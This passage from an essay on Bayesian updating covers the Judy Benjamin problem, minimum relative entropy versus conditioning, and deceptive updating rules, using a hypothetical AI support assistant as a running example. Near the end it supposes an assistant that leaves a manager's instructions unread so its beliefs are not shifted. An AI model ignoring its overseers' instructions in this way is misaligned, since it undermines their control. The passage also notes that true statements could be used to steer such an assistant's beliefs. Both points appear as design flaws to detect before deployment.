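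Q(Red) = P(Red) / (P(Red) + P(Blue) × l)

where l depends on the odds and on the divergence. For MRE, l = exp(d). Their formulas give the following probabilities of Blue.

| Distance minimised | Odds 3:1 | Odds 99:1 | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy with the prior first | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Hellinger | 0.517 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| Relative entropy with the new distribution first (MRE) | 0.533 | 0.654 | 0.667 |
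| Chi-squared | 0.556 | 0.662 | 0.667 |

At certainty (the first row), this divergence is infinite for every distribution that satisfies the constraint, so the 0.667 comes from removing the excluded quarter first and then minimising. The jump in Williams's example remains.

### Holding the probability of Red territory fixed

Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, defend the popular answer and find that it needs no new rule. The Red Headquarters Company area, the Red Second Company area and Blue territory form a partition. If Judy gives them probabilities of 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2, Jeffrey conditioning determines her other probabilities. She multiplies the probability of everything in the Headquarters Company area by 0.75/0.5 and everything in the Second Company area by 0.25/0.5, and leaves probabilities in Blue territory unchanged. Richard Bradley had already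 described this procedure under the name Adams conditioning. Douven and Romeijn show that minimising relative entropy with the prior as the first argument always gives the same result.

This describes the popular answer very well but can hardly justify it, because the third probability, the 1/2 for Blue, is what is in dispute. Eva and colleagues offer an independent argument. Suppose an agent's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. Among the beliefs that satisfy the constraint, the agent should adopt those with the lowest expected penalty, calculated with its old probabilities. These beliefs minimise relative entropy with the prior as the first argument. Eva and colleagues also show that no other f-divergence corresponds in this way to a strictly proper scoring rule, a penalty under which every agent expects its own probabilities to do best.

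Squared error is also a strictly proper rule, but it leads to updates that few people would accept. In one of Levinstein's examples, an agent is nearly sure that a car behind a door is red and that ghosts don't exist. The agent glimpses the car and becomes confident that it isn't red. Minimising the expected squared error then makes the agent roughly undecided about whether ghosts exist.

A supporter of MRE can ask why we should use the old probabilities to evaluate the new ones, when the agent has just learned that some of the old ones were wrong. In Judy's case, a fair answer is that the message directly changes only her odds within Red territory, where it fixes the new odds, and that she has no reason yet to distrust her old opinion on Red against Blue. But this answer again assumes that the message carries no information about Red against Blue.

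McNamara (2024) tries to derive the assumption from the meaning of "if". In *Learning 'If'*, he replaces each possibility with a set of sequences, in the spirit of a theory of conditionals that van Fraassen himself proposed in 1976. Each sequence lists Judy's four quarters in some order, starting with the one she is actually in. The sentence "if I am in Red territory, I am in the Headquarters Company area" is true when the first Red quarter listed is the Headquarters Company area. This holds in 12 of the 24 sequences, including exactly half of those that begin with a Blue quarter. Jeffrey conditioning on the sentence, with its new probability of 3/4, therefore leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2. Conditioning on the sentence as certain gives the same result, so the jump disappears.

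The drawback is that even if Judy is in Blue territory, there must be a fact about which Red quarter she would otherwise be in. That is plausible if the pilot had a fixed plan for each side of the border, but harder to believe if she drifted down at random.

### Grove and Halpern's solution

Grove and Halpern treat the message as a true report of what headquarters believes, and condition on it. They need five assumptions.

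1. Headquarters has a probability for each of the four quarters.
2. Judy doesn't know these probabilities, and she starts with a uniform distribution over all the combinations that sum to 1.
3. Headquarters always sends a message that gives its odds inside Red territory, and sends the correct ones.
4. The figure is slightly rounded, so the message has a positive probability and Judy can condition on it.
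5. Judy trusts headquarters. Her probability for each quarter is the average of the probabilities that headquarters might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is.

They calculate from the second assumption that headquarters' probability for Blue territory is independent of its odds inside Red territory. Judy therefore learns nothing about that probability from hearing the odds. Her average for it was 1/2 before the message, so it stays 1/2 whatever the odds are.

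This holds at certainty too. Grove and Halpern deny that the message "if you are in Red territory, you are almost certainly in the Headquarters Company area" is equivalent to "you are almost certainly not in the Red Second Company area". In their model, if Judy conditions on headquarters giving the Red Second Company area a tiny probability, her own probability of Blue becomes 2/3. If she conditions on headquarters giving it a tiny share of Red territory's probability, Blue stays at 1/2. The first condition is easier to meet by chance when headquarters thinks Red territory unlikely, so learning that it holds makes Blue more likely. The second is equally easy to meet however likely headquarters thinks Red territory is. As with the two kitchen scales, the two conditions describe nearly the same limiting case but include different cases close to it.

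The second of the five assumptions matters most. Grove and Halpern admit that no uniform distribution is uniquely correct, because describing headquarters' beliefs in another way would lead to a different one. One alternative they mention, uniform over the probability of Red territory and the odds inside each half, also keeps the probability of Blue at 1/2. But Judy has no special reason to use any of these distributions if she knows something about how headquarters gets its information.

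### How headquarters might know

Suppose Judy does know how headquarters arrived at odds of 3:1, and consider three possibilities. Headquarters may have sent scouts to the Red Second Company area, who had a two-thirds chance of finding anyone there and found nobody. It may have learned which of two equally likely pilots flew the plane. Both pilots were equally likely to drop people on either side of the border, but over Red territory this one drops them in the Headquarters Company area three times in four, and the other pilot one time in four. Or a patrol may have heard shouting from the Headquarters Company area, which is three times as likely if the platoon is there as if it is anywhere else.

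| Evidence | Probability if in Red Headquarters area | If in Red Second Company area | If in Blue | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts found nobody | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| This pilot flew the plane | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| A patrol heard shouting | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

In each case the odds inside Red territory are 3:1, so headquarters could truthfully send the same message. The scouts' evidence makes Blue more likely than MRE does, and the shouting makes Blue less likely than it was before. Judy should give Blue Williams's probability of 2/3 if the scouts were certain to find anyone in the area they searched, and 1/2 if the pilot never misses the Headquarters Company area. So neither the popular answer nor MRE's is right for every version of the story.

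The same consideration undermined an argument about the case of certainty. In *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, Bovens (2010) compared that case with a puzzle in which an experimenter puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her only on Monday. If it lands tails, he wakes her on both Monday and Tuesday, and in between gives her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. Whenever she wakes, she can rule out one of four combinations, heads and Tuesday, much as Judy can rule out one of four quarters. Bovens concluded that the probabilities of heads and of Red territory should both be 1/3. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (2010), which he wrote with José Luis Ferreira, traces that conclusion to the same error as in the Monty Hall puzzle, conditioning on the content of a message without asking how the source chose it.

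If Judy can't tell how headquarters knows, she might refuse to settle on a single probability. Leendert Huisman argues in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* (2014) that the rational response to messages like hers is generally a family of posteriors. The family accurately reflects what she knows, but it may be too wide to help her. If the safe course is to walk east when Blue is more likely and west when Red is, she can't choose between them using a range that includes both 0.33 and 0.60. She could narrow the range by judging which kind of evidence headquarters probably has, but that amounts to building a message model.

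### Defending the rise

MRE's figure of 0.533 is correct in a special situation. Suppose 1,000 platoons each landed at random, and headquarters reports that exactly three quarters of those in Red territory are in the Headquarters Company area. The most probable number in Red territory is then about 467, because such an uneven split is less unlikely to happen by chance among fewer platoons. If Judy knows only that her platoon is one of the 1,000, she should adopt MRE's figure. In practice, she would suspect that the landings weren't random.

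A defender of MRE can also divide the map into many small, equal squares, count every set of squares as a region where Judy might be, and keep only the regions with three times as many squares from the Red Headquarters Company area as from the Red Second Company area. In a very fine grid, nearly all of these regions include about half of the Blue squares but only about 41% of the Red ones, because a higher share would leave fewer ways to get the 3:1 ratio. Blue territory therefore makes up about 55% of the average region. So one natural notion of ignorance does favour Blue, but it doesn't reproduce MRE's answer, and Judy's story gives no reason to treat every region as equally likely.

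Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, suggests that by using maximum entropy, Judy charitably assumes that her informant's report leaves out no relevant information. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, disputes this description of what MRE assumes and adds an example that favours Douven and Romeijn's distance instead. Whoever is right about MRE, the charitable assumption fits this story badly, because the radio died mid-transmission and headquarters may have been about to say something about Blue territory.

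### Learning "if A, then C"

Judy's message is one instance of the wider problem of what to believe on learning an ordinary conditional. Most writers on the subject read "if A, then C" as a constraint on the probability of C given A. If that probability becomes 1, the constraint rules out only "A and not C", so conditioning applies. Conditioning normally makes the antecedent, A, less likely, as in the earlier case of the dented box. Karl Popper and David Miller pointed out this drop in 1983, and it often looks wrong.

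In an example by Douven and Romeijn, Sarah and her sister plan to have drinks at sunset at a hotel. It might rain, but then they could sit inside. Her sister later learns that a wedding party has reserved the inside area in case of rain, and tells Sarah, "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners". Sarah should rule out drinks in the rain, but surely she should not think rain less likely than before.

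Eva and colleagues answer that Sarah has learned more than the conditional. Her sister must have had a reason for saying it, so Sarah should also condition on there being something, unrelated to the weather, that stops them from sitting inside. Once she does, the probability that it rains and they have drinks is already zero, so the conditional adds nothing, and her probability of rain doesn't change. *Learning conditionals* likewise uses the norms that govern what people may assert to defend ordinary conditioning against a new rule proposed by Justin Khoo.

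Eva and colleagues' solution to another example is less convincing. Harry is surprised to see his friend Sue buying a ski outfit. He doubts that she passed a recent exam. Then Tom tells him that if she passed, her father will take her skiing, and Harry becomes more confident that she passed. Eva and colleagues attribute his increased confidence to the outfit rather than to the conditional. They assume that Sue would have been very unlikely to buy an outfit if she had failed.

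Suppose Harry gives Sue a probability of 0.2 of having passed her exam and 0.02 of going on a ski trip, whether or not she passed. He thinks she would buy a ski outfit with probability 0.5 if she were going skiing and 0.01 if not. Seeing her buy one makes a trip more likely but is no evidence about the exam, so the probability of a pass stays at 0.2. If he now rules out "passed and no trip", it falls to 0.11. But suppose he takes Tom's words to mean that her father has promised a trip if she passes, a promise he might have made whatever the exam result. A trip then becomes certain given a pass and remains at 0.02 given a failure. The outfit is now strong evidence of a pass, and the probability of a pass rises to 0.86. The outfit alone could raise that probability only if Harry had already connected the exam with skiing, and then he should have become more confident in the shop, before Tom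 spoke.

For conditionals that are less than certain, Eva and colleagues still use the divergence that takes the prior as its first argument, and they add a condition on the probability of A. Learning the conditional should make A more likely if the agent thought C more likely than not, and less likely if the agent thought C less likely than not. If the agent's prior probability for C was exactly 1/2, the probability of A should stay the same. Judy's prior probability of being on the Headquarters Company side of the map was 1/2, so her probability of being in Red territory doesn't change.

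Günther and Trpin (2022), in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*, find counterexamples to each part of this strategy. Bob expects Laura to perform a rain dance tomorrow. When he hears that she will do it if it is sunny, the strategy makes him more confident of sunshine. When someone who thinks a match will probably go ahead learns that rain would cancel it, the strategy makes them lower the probability of rain. For Harry, who thought the ski trip unlikely, the strategy lowers the probability that Sue passed. Günther and Trpin extend the strategy so that the agent can first take in other facts, such as the ski outfit, but it still gives the wrong results in the weather cases. They also note that if Judy's prior for the Headquarters Company side had been 0.6, the strategy would have made Red territory more likely, though the message would have given her no more information about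 it than in the original case.

They accept that the strategy suits some conditionals, which they call evidential. If you are nearly certain that the match will go ahead, and learn that rain would stop it, you have some reason to expect a dry day. Whether that is a good reason depends on why you were nearly certain. If the organiser had read the forecast before telling you the match would go ahead, you should now think rain less likely. If you had assumed that players don't mind getting wet, the conditional shows that you were wrong, and you should now doubt that the match will go ahead.

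Douven and Romeijn discuss a similar case, in which Kate learns that if Henry robbed a jeweller, he also shot him. She thinks Henry is incapable of shooting anyone, so she becomes less inclined to believe that he was the robber. They propose a weighted Hellinger distance, in which a higher weight on a possibility makes its probability harder to change. In one of their numerical examples, A starts with a probability of 0.8, and the agent learns odds of 3:1 between two possibilities inside A. With equal weights, A ends at 0.71. With a weight of 100 on two of the four possibilities, it ends at 0.13. The weights can describe almost any reaction, but to set them, an agent must already know which of its beliefs should change. Douven and Romeijn accept that choosing the weights may be a skill rather than a calculation.

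### The support assistant

This illustration uses the numbers from the Judy Benjamin problem. An AI assistant sorts messages sent to a company's support desk. It expects half of them to concern billing, and half of the billing messages to ask for a refund. A manager adds the line "3 in 4 billing messages are refund requests". If the assistant treats this line as a constraint and applies MRE, its probability that the next message concerns billing falls from 0.5 to 0.467.

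An error of three percentage points might escape notice, but it grows if the manager adds more lines like the first. Suppose the manager adds nine about billing messages: three in four mention an invoice, three in four include an amount of money, and so on. Each feature initially has probability 1/2 for every kind of message, and the features are independent. Each line then multiplies the odds of billing by 0.877, so the assistant expects fewer billing messages as the manager describes them in more detail. After ten lines the odds are exp(−1.31), or 0.27, and the probability of billing is about 0.21.

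This affects how the assistant sorts real messages. Suppose a billing message has seven of the ten features. Each feature present multiplies the odds of billing by 0.75/0.5, and each one missing multiplies them by 0.25/0.5, so together they multiply the odds by 2.1. From even odds, the assistant would give billing a probability of 0.68, but from 0.21 it reaches only 0.37 and sends the message to the wrong team. The ten lines lower the odds by just enough to cancel the evidence from a message with as many of the features as the average billing message.

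Here the fall is an error if the manager wrote the lines after reading the billing folder. He would have found the same proportions whether the folder held a tenth of the company's messages or nine tenths, so his lines are not evidence of its size. The designer can prevent the error by adding a second condition, Q(billing) = 0.5, to each constraint. MRE then gives the same answer as Adams conditioning. The designer could also switch to the divergence with the prior first, but that would affect every other update too and bring back the invented connections between unrelated instructions.

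The probability of billing should fall if refund requests make up three quarters of billing messages because other billing messages have gone elsewhere. For example, the company may have opened a separate address for questions about invoices, and two thirds of the billing messages that aren't refund requests now go there. Of every 1,000 messages that used to arrive, the desk still gets 250 refund requests and 500 messages about other subjects, but only 83 other billing messages. The probability of billing should then be 0.40, which is lower than the MRE result. If the company has instead charged some customers twice, and refund requests have tripled while everything else has stayed the same, the probability of billing should rise to 0.67.

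The manager could truthfully write the same line in all of these situations. If the assistant doesn't know which one it is in, it should keep the probability of billing unchanged and ask him what has changed. It can also track the share of incoming messages that concern billing, and this count will soon be better evidence of that share than the wording of his line.

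## Whether the two rules can be made to agree

Before the manager wrote anything, the support assistant could have calculated that being told what share of billing messages were refund requests would make it wrongly think billing messages were rarer, unless the share was the half it already expected. An agent that conditions can never foresee that a piece of information could lower a probability but not raise it.

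Conditioning is a special case of MRE, and Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, conclude that the two are "completely compatible". But an agent that uses both rules also needs to know whether MRE is a case of conditioning. It is if, when the information isn't an event, the agent would reach MRE's answer by conditioning on the message under some message model. MRE is then a convenient shortcut. Otherwise, the agent responds to events in one way and to constraints in another, and the two can conflict.

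### The expected-posterior condition

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 10% chance of having a virus and orders a test. She expects a positive result with probability 0.2, which would raise the chance to 40%, and a negative result with probability 0.8, which would lower it to 2.5%. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1, her prior. This holds for every agent that conditions. If P(m) is the probability of message m and Qₘ is the posterior after it, then for any event A

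P(A) = sum over all messages of P(m) × Qₘ(A)

Van Fraassen and Halpern, in *Updating Probability*, describe a doctor who violates this condition, called the expected-posterior condition. She says that a positive test result will at least double the probability that a patient has the virus, and that a negative result will leave it unchanged. If 10% of all patients have the virus, it can't be true that 20% of those who test positive have it and 10% of those who test negative have it, so either her prior is too low or one of her posteriors is too high.

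Conversely, a policy that meets the condition has a message model. The message model for the odd rain forecasts relied on this. Van Fraassen and Halpern prove it for a finite number of posteriors, and give an equivalent test that needs no weights. For every quantity, the value the agent expects now must lie strictly between the lowest and highest values it might come to expect, unless all three are equal.

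Many policies other than conditioning satisfy the condition. Someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and then applies Jeffrey conditioning satisfies it, provided that looking could have either lowered or raised the probability that the cloth is green. The condition also applies only to learning. An insurer's system that prices policies on a stipulated accident rate of 2% hasn't changed its beliefs, so it has no posterior to average.

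### A bet against a predictable agent

Gaifman and Vasudevan use bets to show what is wrong with breaking the condition. In the die example with a uniform prior, the event that the die lands on 2, 3, 4 or 5 has a prior probability of 2/3. If the agent learns that the average roll is 5, MRE lowers this probability to 0.50, and MRE also lowers it for any other average except 3.5.

Now offer the agent a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. It will pay 67p for the ticket today. Tomorrow, after someone announces the average, it will sell the ticket back for less, and if the average is 5 it will accept 50p. It has then lost 17p however the die lands. (Gaifman and Vasudevan choose slightly different stakes, with which the agent can never win and loses if the event fails to happen.)

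Some philosophers object that rationality only requires an agent's beliefs to fit together at any one time. They say a loss from bets made on two different days doesn't show that the agent is irrational, since people do change their minds for good reasons. Gaifman and Vasudevan reply that an updating method is a default that the agent should follow unless it has learned something besides the constraint, and that the passing of a day is not in itself a reason to depart from the method. They also give a version of the betting argument in which the agent accepts all the bets at once, some of them conditional on what is announced.

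Their argument requires the agent only to notice that its probability can fall but not rise, and to admit that an average other than 3.5 is possible. An agent that won't admit this has no reason to listen to the announcement. The agent doesn't need to have probabilities for the possible announcements.

### The Friedman-Shimony theorem

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony proved that, for constraints on an average, an agent that uses maximum entropy can satisfy the expected-posterior condition only if it is certain beforehand that the average it learns will be the one its prior already implies. For the die, the proof is as follows.

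1. The agent starts with a probability of 1/6 for each face and expects to learn the die's average, m. Maximum entropy then gives face x the probability exp(λx) / Z, where λ depends on m. If m is 3.5, λ is zero and nothing changes.
2. Let w(m) be the agent's probability that the announced average will be m. The expected-posterior condition requires that, for every face x, the sum of w(m) × exp(λx) / Z over all possible averages equals 1/6.
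3. Now treat that sum as a curve, by letting x take values between the whole numbers. When λ isn't zero, exp(λx) curves upwards everywhere, because its second derivative, λ² × exp(λx), is positive. If any weight falls on an average other than 3.5, the whole sum therefore curves upwards too.
4. A curve that bends upwards everywhere can meet a horizontal line at two points at most. But this one has to be at height 1/6 for all six faces.
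5. So no weight can fall on any average other than 3.5. The agent must be certain in advance that this is the number it will hear.

It may help to see the condition fail. Suppose the agent thinks the average is equally likely to be 2 or 5.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior if the average is 2 | 0.478 | 0.255 | 0.136 | 0.072 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| Posterior if the average is 5 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |
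| Average of the two | 0.249 | 0.147 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.147 | 0.249 |
| Prior | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Either announcement moves probability from the middle faces to the ends, so no choice of weights can restore the prior.

The original theorem assumed that one outcome has exactly the average value, which no face of a die does. *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (Shimony, 1973) removed this assumption with the argument about curves, which works whenever the quantity has at least three different values. With only two values, as for a coin, the average fixes the probability of each side, so MRE is the same as Jeffrey conditioning and there is no conflict.

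An announcement that gives a range does not help either. Maximum entropy moves the expected value only as far as the nearest edge of the range, so the agent would have to be certain that any range it heard would include 3.5, as Friedman (1973) points out in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*.

According to Yu, Seidenfeld argued in 1986 that, in general, MRE agrees with conditioning only in a degenerate model, one that makes the uninformative announcement practically certain, and that MRE therefore isn't an extension of conditioning. In 1987 he showed that constraints on conditional probabilities, like the one in Judy Benjamin's message, cause the same problem whatever the prior.

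Tribus and Motroni quickly defended maximum entropy in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"* (1972), taking the theorem as proof that maximum entropy is consistent with Bayes. In their view, "the expected value is 3.5" and "I have no reason to prefer any face" lead to the same probabilities because they mean the same thing. Friedman replied that the first statement gives information about the die, while the second only admits ignorance. An engineer who has measured a die's average as 3.5 knows more about it than someone who has never seen it, even though both assign each face a probability of 1/6.

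Jaynes had a better defence, which Friedman and Shimony themselves had called promising. An agent may have no well-defined probability for "the evidence will show that the average is 5", and so no value for w(m). The theorem then doesn't apply, but Gaifman and Vasudevan's bet is unaffected because it doesn't use w(m).

### Skyrms's long run of rolls

The theorem still allows the two rules to agree if we accept near certainty about the average, and Skyrms used this possibility. In *Maximum Entropy Inference as a Special Case of Conditionalization* (1985), he enlarged the list of possibilities from one roll to a long run of rolls. The agent gives each of the 6ᴺ possible runs of N rolls the same probability. It interprets "the average is 5" to mean that the average of the run is 5 or very close to it. That is an event in the enlarged space, so the agent can condition on it by ruling out all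 runs with other averages.

With two rolls, three runs average exactly 5: a 4 then a 6, two 5s, and a 6 then a 4. Conditioning therefore gives 4, 5 and 6 each a probability of 1/3 on the first roll. As the runs get longer, lower faces become possible, and the probabilities approach the maximum entropy solution.

| Rolls in the run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
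| 5 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.146 | 0.268 | 0.461 |
| Limit as the run grows | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |

Conditioning therefore gives MRE's answer, or comes as close to it as you like, under at least one message model. The theorem still holds, because in this model the agent is almost certain that a long run of rolls will average about 3.5. For 100 rolls, the agent assigns a probability of less than one in 10¹⁹ to an average of 5 or more.

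The model gives every run the same probability, which amounts to being sure that the die is fair and its rolls are independent. As with the coin whose bias the agent never doubted, seeing 100 rolls average 5 would leave the probability of a 6 on the next roll at 1/6. The 0.478 is the probability of a 6 on a roll within the run, so it applies to future rolls only if the run includes every roll the die will ever make.

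Friedman had already rejected the assumption that the rolls are independent. If the first few thousand rolls strongly favour some faces, later rolls probably will too, so the rolls can't be independent for an agent that doesn't know how the die is weighted.

### Harmless, or everybody's problem

Yu defends Skyrms with a dilemma. Either the Friedman-Shimony theorem is a harmless consequence of enlarging the space in Skyrms's way, or it raises a problem for every way of enlarging the space. If the second is true, conditioning can't handle such information at all, and critics of MRE must give up conditioning, the rule they favour, as well as MRE.

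The argument for harmlessness is that probability one is not absolute certainty. In an infinite space, an event can have probability zero and still be possible. Skyrms's agent assigns probability one to the average being close to 3.5, but it can still be told that the average is 5, rule out the runs that don't fit, and update. In support, Yu cites the physicist Arthur Hobson, who wrote in 1972 that even "certain" inductive predictions are only the best available on the data and may be wrong.

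I think Shimony's answer to Hobson also works against Yu. If a die's centre of mass is slightly nearer one face, the opposite face comes up more often. An agent that knows only that the die is a cube with spots on it doesn't know where the centre of mass is. To be sure of an average of 3.5, it would have to give probability zero to nearly every possible position of the centre of mass, which is odd for a method meant to reflect the agent's ignorance.

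A further, practical difficulty is that Skyrms's agent updates on "5" only because it trusts the announcement completely. Suppose it allowed one chance in a billion that the informant would say "5" by mistake. With a run of 100 rolls, a mistake would then be at least ten billion times as likely as a true report, so the agent would dismiss the report and still believe in an average of about 3.5. The fault lies in the model, which makes an average of 5 far too improbable, given that ordinary loaded dice are not that rare.

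The other half of the dilemma starts from the fact that, in any enlarged space, the agent has probabilities for what it will hear. Fixing any two of its prior, its updating rule and those probabilities restricts the third. Yu infers that a rule that forces all the probability onto one announcement is no different in kind from a rule that imposes a milder restriction.

One of Yu's own comparisons suggests otherwise. The agent could list every possible bias of the die instead of runs of rolls, and treat all the biases as equally likely. Each bias is a way of dividing the probability among the six faces. Grove and Halpern used a space of this kind for the Judy Benjamin problem. Such a space also gives each face a prior of 1/6, and conditioning on an average of 5 gives faces 1 to 6 probabilities of 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.54.

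| | Runs of 100 fair rolls | All biases equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand of an average of 5 or more | less than 1 in 10¹⁹ | 1 in 120 |
| Probability of a 6 after learning that the average is 5 | about 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Does the agent learn from earlier rolls? | no | yes |

An agent that gives an average of 5 or more a probability of 1/120 may be wrong about how often dice are loaded, but it can examine some dice and adjust the figure. Skyrms's agent can't take loaded dice seriously at all until it hears of one. I think this is a difference in kind, so the theorem isn't a problem for every agent.

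Yu is right that the alternative isn't neutral either. Nothing in the die example makes all biases equally likely, and a different weighting would give a different answer. Yu also points out that MRE handles news about an average and news about a variance by the same method, whereas a critic who insists on fixed probabilities for each kind of news may need separate formulas. Defenders of message models have to accept that extra work.

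### Two overlapping events

Grünwald and Halpern found that MRE fails even on the simplest constraint that Jeffrey conditioning can't handle, a message that gives new probabilities to two overlapping events. The problem is therefore not limited to averages.

For instance, suppose the shop's assistant thinks a customer has a 50% chance of wanting a refund and, independently, a 50% chance of being in a hurry. Each morning the manager writes either "70% of today's customers want refunds and 70% are in a hurry" or the same line with 30% in both places. Whichever line the manager writes, updating by MRE matches the stated percentages and keeps the two features independent.

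| Customer | Prior | After "70%" | After "30%" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a refund, in a hurry | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Wants a refund, no hurry | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| No refund, in a hurry | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| No refund, no hurry | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

The two lines must be equally likely, because otherwise the average probability of a refund wouldn't be 0.5. But the probability that a customer has both features or neither rises from 0.50 to 0.58 whichever line the manager writes. The assistant has overlooked that the two features tend to occur together, since both are common on some days and rare on others.

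The system can't fix this by using the last column as its prior. MRE would then carry the new link between the features into each posterior, and the average for "refund, in a hurry" would be 0.32 instead of 0.29.

Grünwald and Halpern's theorem covers any case with these features:

- All four combinations of the two events are possible.
- The source has two possible messages and sometimes sends each.
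- Each message gives both events a probability strictly between 0 and 1.
- The messages are accurate, so that when the source says "70%", the probability really is 70%.

MRE can then match conditioning for both messages only if both are "Jeffrey-like". A message is Jeffrey-like if updating on one of its two figures also gives the other its stated value. "70% want refunds and 50% are in a hurry" is Jeffrey-like because the assistant already had 50% for being in a hurry, and updating on the refund figure leaves that unchanged. With more than two messages there are exceptions, but they are isolated. For almost every set of frequencies with which the source might send its messages, no message model makes MRE correct.

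"Almost every" here means that if you picked the frequencies at random from a continuous range, you would hit an exception with probability zero. But managers don't pick figures that way. A manager who knows only about refunds may well send only Jeffrey-like messages, and MRE would work perfectly well for his assistant.

Grünwald and Halpern add that MRE is nearly right when the message reports the average of many independent outcomes whose probabilities the agent already knows. This is Skyrms's case, and it explains much of MRE's success in practice.

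### Deceptive and shifty methods

Gaifman and Vasudevan call an updating method deceptive if there is an event whose probability falls under every constraint of a given kind, except those that change nothing. The name fits because the stated prior can't be the agent's real degree of belief. An agent who knows that its probability for an event may well fall and won't rise should already have lowered it.

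They prove that MRE is always deceptive for constraints on a conditional probability. For constraints on an average, it is deceptive only in some cases. With a uniform prior, it is deceptive if some run of consecutive values, shorter than the whole list, has the same average as the whole list. On a die, 2 to 5 and 3 to 4 are both such runs. They explain that shifting the average takes the least relative entropy when probability moves from the middle to the ends, where it has more leverage, like weight on a seesaw.

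They also object to using the method to choose a first prior, when there is no earlier belief for it to contradict. Abe is about to draw a fruit from a bag of apples and pears. He will soon learn what share of the apples are expensive, and will then set his probabilities by maximum entropy. He can already tell that he will consider a pear more likely than an apple, unless the share is one half. Judy would face the same oddity if she knew in advance what form her message would take.

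If Abe instead asked what share of the pears are expensive, he would end up expecting an apple. Gaifman and Vasudevan call a method "shifty" if an agent can steer its beliefs in this way by choosing which question to ask. An agent can do the same with the die. If faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are renumbered 4, 5, 6, 1, 2 and 3, news about the average of the new numbers can only raise the probability of rolling an old 2, 3, 4 or 5. A new average of 5 makes that probability 0.79, whereas an old average of 5 would have made it 0.50.

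They exempt Jaynes from these charges, because he thought that maximum entropy applies only when the agent knows which quantity matters physically. He noted that makers of dice hollow out the spots, so the faces with more spots are lighter and come up slightly more often. Someone who knows this has a reason to care about the average of the ordinary numbers but not of the renumbered ones. This answers the charges for the die, but a manager's line about billing messages seldom comes with similar knowledge of which quantity matters.

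A method can break the expected-posterior condition without being deceptive. Suppose a complaint leads to an apology that costs the shop nothing, a replacement that costs £10 or a refund that costs £30, and the assistant starts by giving each outcome a probability of 1/3. No smaller group of these outcomes has the same average cost as all three, so by another of Gaifman and Vasudevan's theorems, each outcome's probability can rise or fall, depending on the constraint. They regard breaking the condition in this way as a milder fault than deceptiveness.

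I doubt it is much milder. A ticket might pay £2 for an apology and £1 for a refund but cost its holder £3 for a replacement. Before any news, the assistant thinks the ticket is worth nothing. If it learns that complaints cost £20 on average, it values the ticket at 16p, and if the average is £5, at 44p. Because exponentials curve upwards, learning any average other than the one it started with raises the ticket's value. The assistant will therefore give the ticket away today and pay to get it back tomorrow. No single event's probability drifts in a predictable direction, but the value of this combination of events does, and van Fraassen and Halpern's test detects this.

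Not everyone accepts that violating the condition is a fault. Van Fraassen and Halpern report that Williamson defends MRE's violations of it. Skyrms concluded that maximum entropy avoids incoherence "by a hair's breadth".

### Predictable drift in an AI system

A predictable drift in an AI system's beliefs can do harm even though few people will offer the system bets on dice. The manager's ten lines about billing messages accidentally made the support assistant expect fewer of them, and someone else could use the same method on purpose. He could also make it expect more billing messages by describing all the other messages. Checking his statements wouldn't expose him, because they would all be true.

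The drift can also give an AI system a reason to avoid instructions. Suppose a company keeps a billing specialist on shift as long as its assistant assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to the next message being about billing. The assistant's current probability is 0.51. The manager is about to tell it what share of billing messages are refund requests, and the assistant expects the answer to be half. If he says three in four, MRE will lower its probability to 0.48 and it will send the specialist home. Judged by what the assistant believes now, the share of refund requests has no bearing on whether the specialist should stay, so reading the manager's figure can only cause a mistake. An assistant that plans ahead and can choose what to read might therefore leave it unread. An agent that updates by conditioning has no such motive, because it never expects free information to make its decisions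 worse.

A designer can check for drift before deploying the assistant. For each kind of line a manager might write, she can try several figures and compare the posteriors with the prior. Whatever share of refund requests she tries, the probability of billing never rises above its prior of 0.5, which is enough to reveal the problem. To catch drifts like the ticket's, she can use a short linear program to search for positive weights that average the posteriors back to the prior. If it finds none, no message model will make MRE agree with conditioning on those messages.

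## Combining several instructions, new data and later corrections

The ten lines about billing messages arrived together and could all be true at once. More often, a manager adds lines over several weeks, data arrives in between, and some new lines replace old ones. Each time a new line or new data arrives, the assistant has to work out which earlier lines still hold.

### An odd roll from a die that averages 3.5

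An agent believes that a die's average roll is 3.5 and gives every face a probability of 1/6. It then learns that the die has landed on an odd number. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *Selecting Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, use this example from Seidenfeld to show that maximum entropy can conflict with conditioning even when what the agent learns is an ordinary event.

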